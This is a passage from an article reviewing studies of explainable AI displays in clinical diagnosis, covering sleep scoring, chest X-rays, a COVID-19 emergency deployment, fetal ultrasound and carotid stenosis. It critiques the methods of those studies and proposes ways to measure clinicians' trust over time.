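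Some feature plots showed that the AI's supposed logic was too simple, for example because it relied on the distance from the main tumour. In interviews, readers often blamed the explanation for this instead of the AI. An explanation that exposes a model's faults can therefore get worse ratings than one that hides them, which is a serious problem for any study that uses satisfaction to choose between displays.

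*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) also found enthusiasm for transparency, this time with a real model. Eight professional scorers marked brief disruptions of sleep in recordings of brain activity and other signals. They worked manually, with an opaque AI, and with a transparent version that showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had mattered most. They used the AI either from the start or to check their own scoring afterwards.

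Seven of the eight participants were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes. When participants used the AI as a check, the median improvement in marking individual events was about 30% greater with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster than using it as a check.

The 30% may not all be due to transparency, because each combination of version and timing had its own overnight recording. The AI had detected 95% of the true events on the recording for the transparent check but only 85% on the one for the opaque check, so scorers had more correct suggestions to accept in the transparent condition. Kraft and colleagues could have separated the effect of transparency from that of the recording by rotating the recordings between conditions. They asked about trust after the scorers had used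 both versions, and designed the questions mainly to assess the transparent one, so the answers don't measure how much transparency changed trust.

### Explanations written as text

None of the 33 explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues identified produces a written report or a conversation. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) included both when they compared displays for chest X-rays in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*.

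 They surveyed 33 people, whom they call physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12%, or about four people, specialised in radiology. Participants rated each display from 1 to 5:

| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
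| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

A box combined with a report ranked first on every question, while the heatmap scored below the bare diagnosis on three of the four. Doctors may like the pairing because radiologists already give them a mark on the film and a paragraph of findings. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that familiarity helped the report's scores.

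A familiar report doesn't necessarily explain the prediction. In the paper's example, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report offered as its explanation describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions atelectasis.

Participants also saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each display. Across all displays, 50% trusted the wrong diagnoses. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. These figures don't show that explanations caused the errors, because participants did not first diagnose the same films without AI, and with only two films per display, one difficult film could make a display look dangerous. The survey did not measure perceived transparency or include a trust scale, so it can't show whether text makes a tool seem more transparent to clinicians.

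### In hospitals

Ud Din and colleagues classified only four of the 51 studies they reviewed as prospective evaluations with real or nearly real patient encounters. Shi and colleagues also found few prospective evaluations when they mapped ultrasound research.

The best-known deployment took place in a San Diego emergency department during the first wave of COVID-19. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues described it in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*. Their software, which displayed a heatmap, was designed to help physicians spot hazy or solid-looking areas of lung that can indicate pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 participating physicians did not change their diagnoses, and take this as a warning that good results in experiments may not carry over to the clinic.

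That account may be too negative. Albert Hsiao, a co-author of the deployment paper, said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that emergency doctors had found what appears to be the same tool useful in a quarter of their patients. Both statements could be true, because a doctor can find a tool useful without changing a diagnosis, for example when it confirms her reading. But neither gives the share of diagnoses or treatment decisions that the tool changed.

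Carlile and colleagues aimed to describe physicians' first experiences with the software, not to compare versions of it. Even if no diagnosis changed, the study couldn't show whether the heatmap was the reason. The physicians may already have agreed with the AI, or other evidence, such as symptoms and laboratory tests, may have mattered more than the X-ray.

Results for ultrasound were more favourable. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) evaluated explanations for fetal growth scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The software explained its assessment of an image by marking anatomical structures and commenting on image quality. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians found the marked structures useful in 72.4% of cases. Sonographers already check for those structures to judge whether they have captured the right view, so the explanation fits their usual practice. However, the 72.4%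 is a usefulness rating, not a measure of improvement over the same software without explanations.

A smaller study of fetal ultrasound, done outside routine care, compared AI predictions with and without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days with an added explanation. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the further improvement from the explanation was not (p = 0.6).

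The test for that last difference was weaker than it needed to be because the researchers analysed the three stages as if each had different participants, although the same ten clinicians completed them all. The study could therefore have missed a real benefit of a day or two, or a benefit to some clinicians and harm to others.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a real-time tool for grading carotid stenosis, a narrowing of the main arteries that carry blood to the brain. Ud Din and colleagues report a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres and contrast this with the outcome in the emergency department. They suggest that clinical context, specialty and explanation design could account for the difference. The quality of the predictions could also explain it. Their summary gives no separate result for the explanation, so the carotid study, as they describe it, shows that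 a tool with explanations can help in a clinic but not that the explanations themselves helped.

### After months of use

None of the 51 studies examined how clinicians' responses to explanations change over long periods. Clinicians might learn which heatmaps accompany wrong predictions, stop looking at the heatmaps, or lose some of their own skill by depending on the tool, but nobody has measured how common these outcomes are.

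The mammography readers' growing comfort with heatmaps comes closest to evidence of change, but it developed over the course of a single study. The readers may have learned to interpret the maps, or the maps may simply have stopped bothering them. The experienced radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed said they had learned where their tools often err, but an interview can't establish how accurate that knowledge was or whether the explanations contributed to it.

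A hospital that already uses such a tool could find out with little disruption by switching the explanation off in randomly chosen weeks and asking radiologists the same few questions about transparency and trust in weeks with and without it. Every three months, it could also give them a short test in which they predict where the tool will fail on a new set of archived films. If ratings rose over the year while test scores stayed the same, the radiologists would have become more comfortable with the tool without understanding it better.
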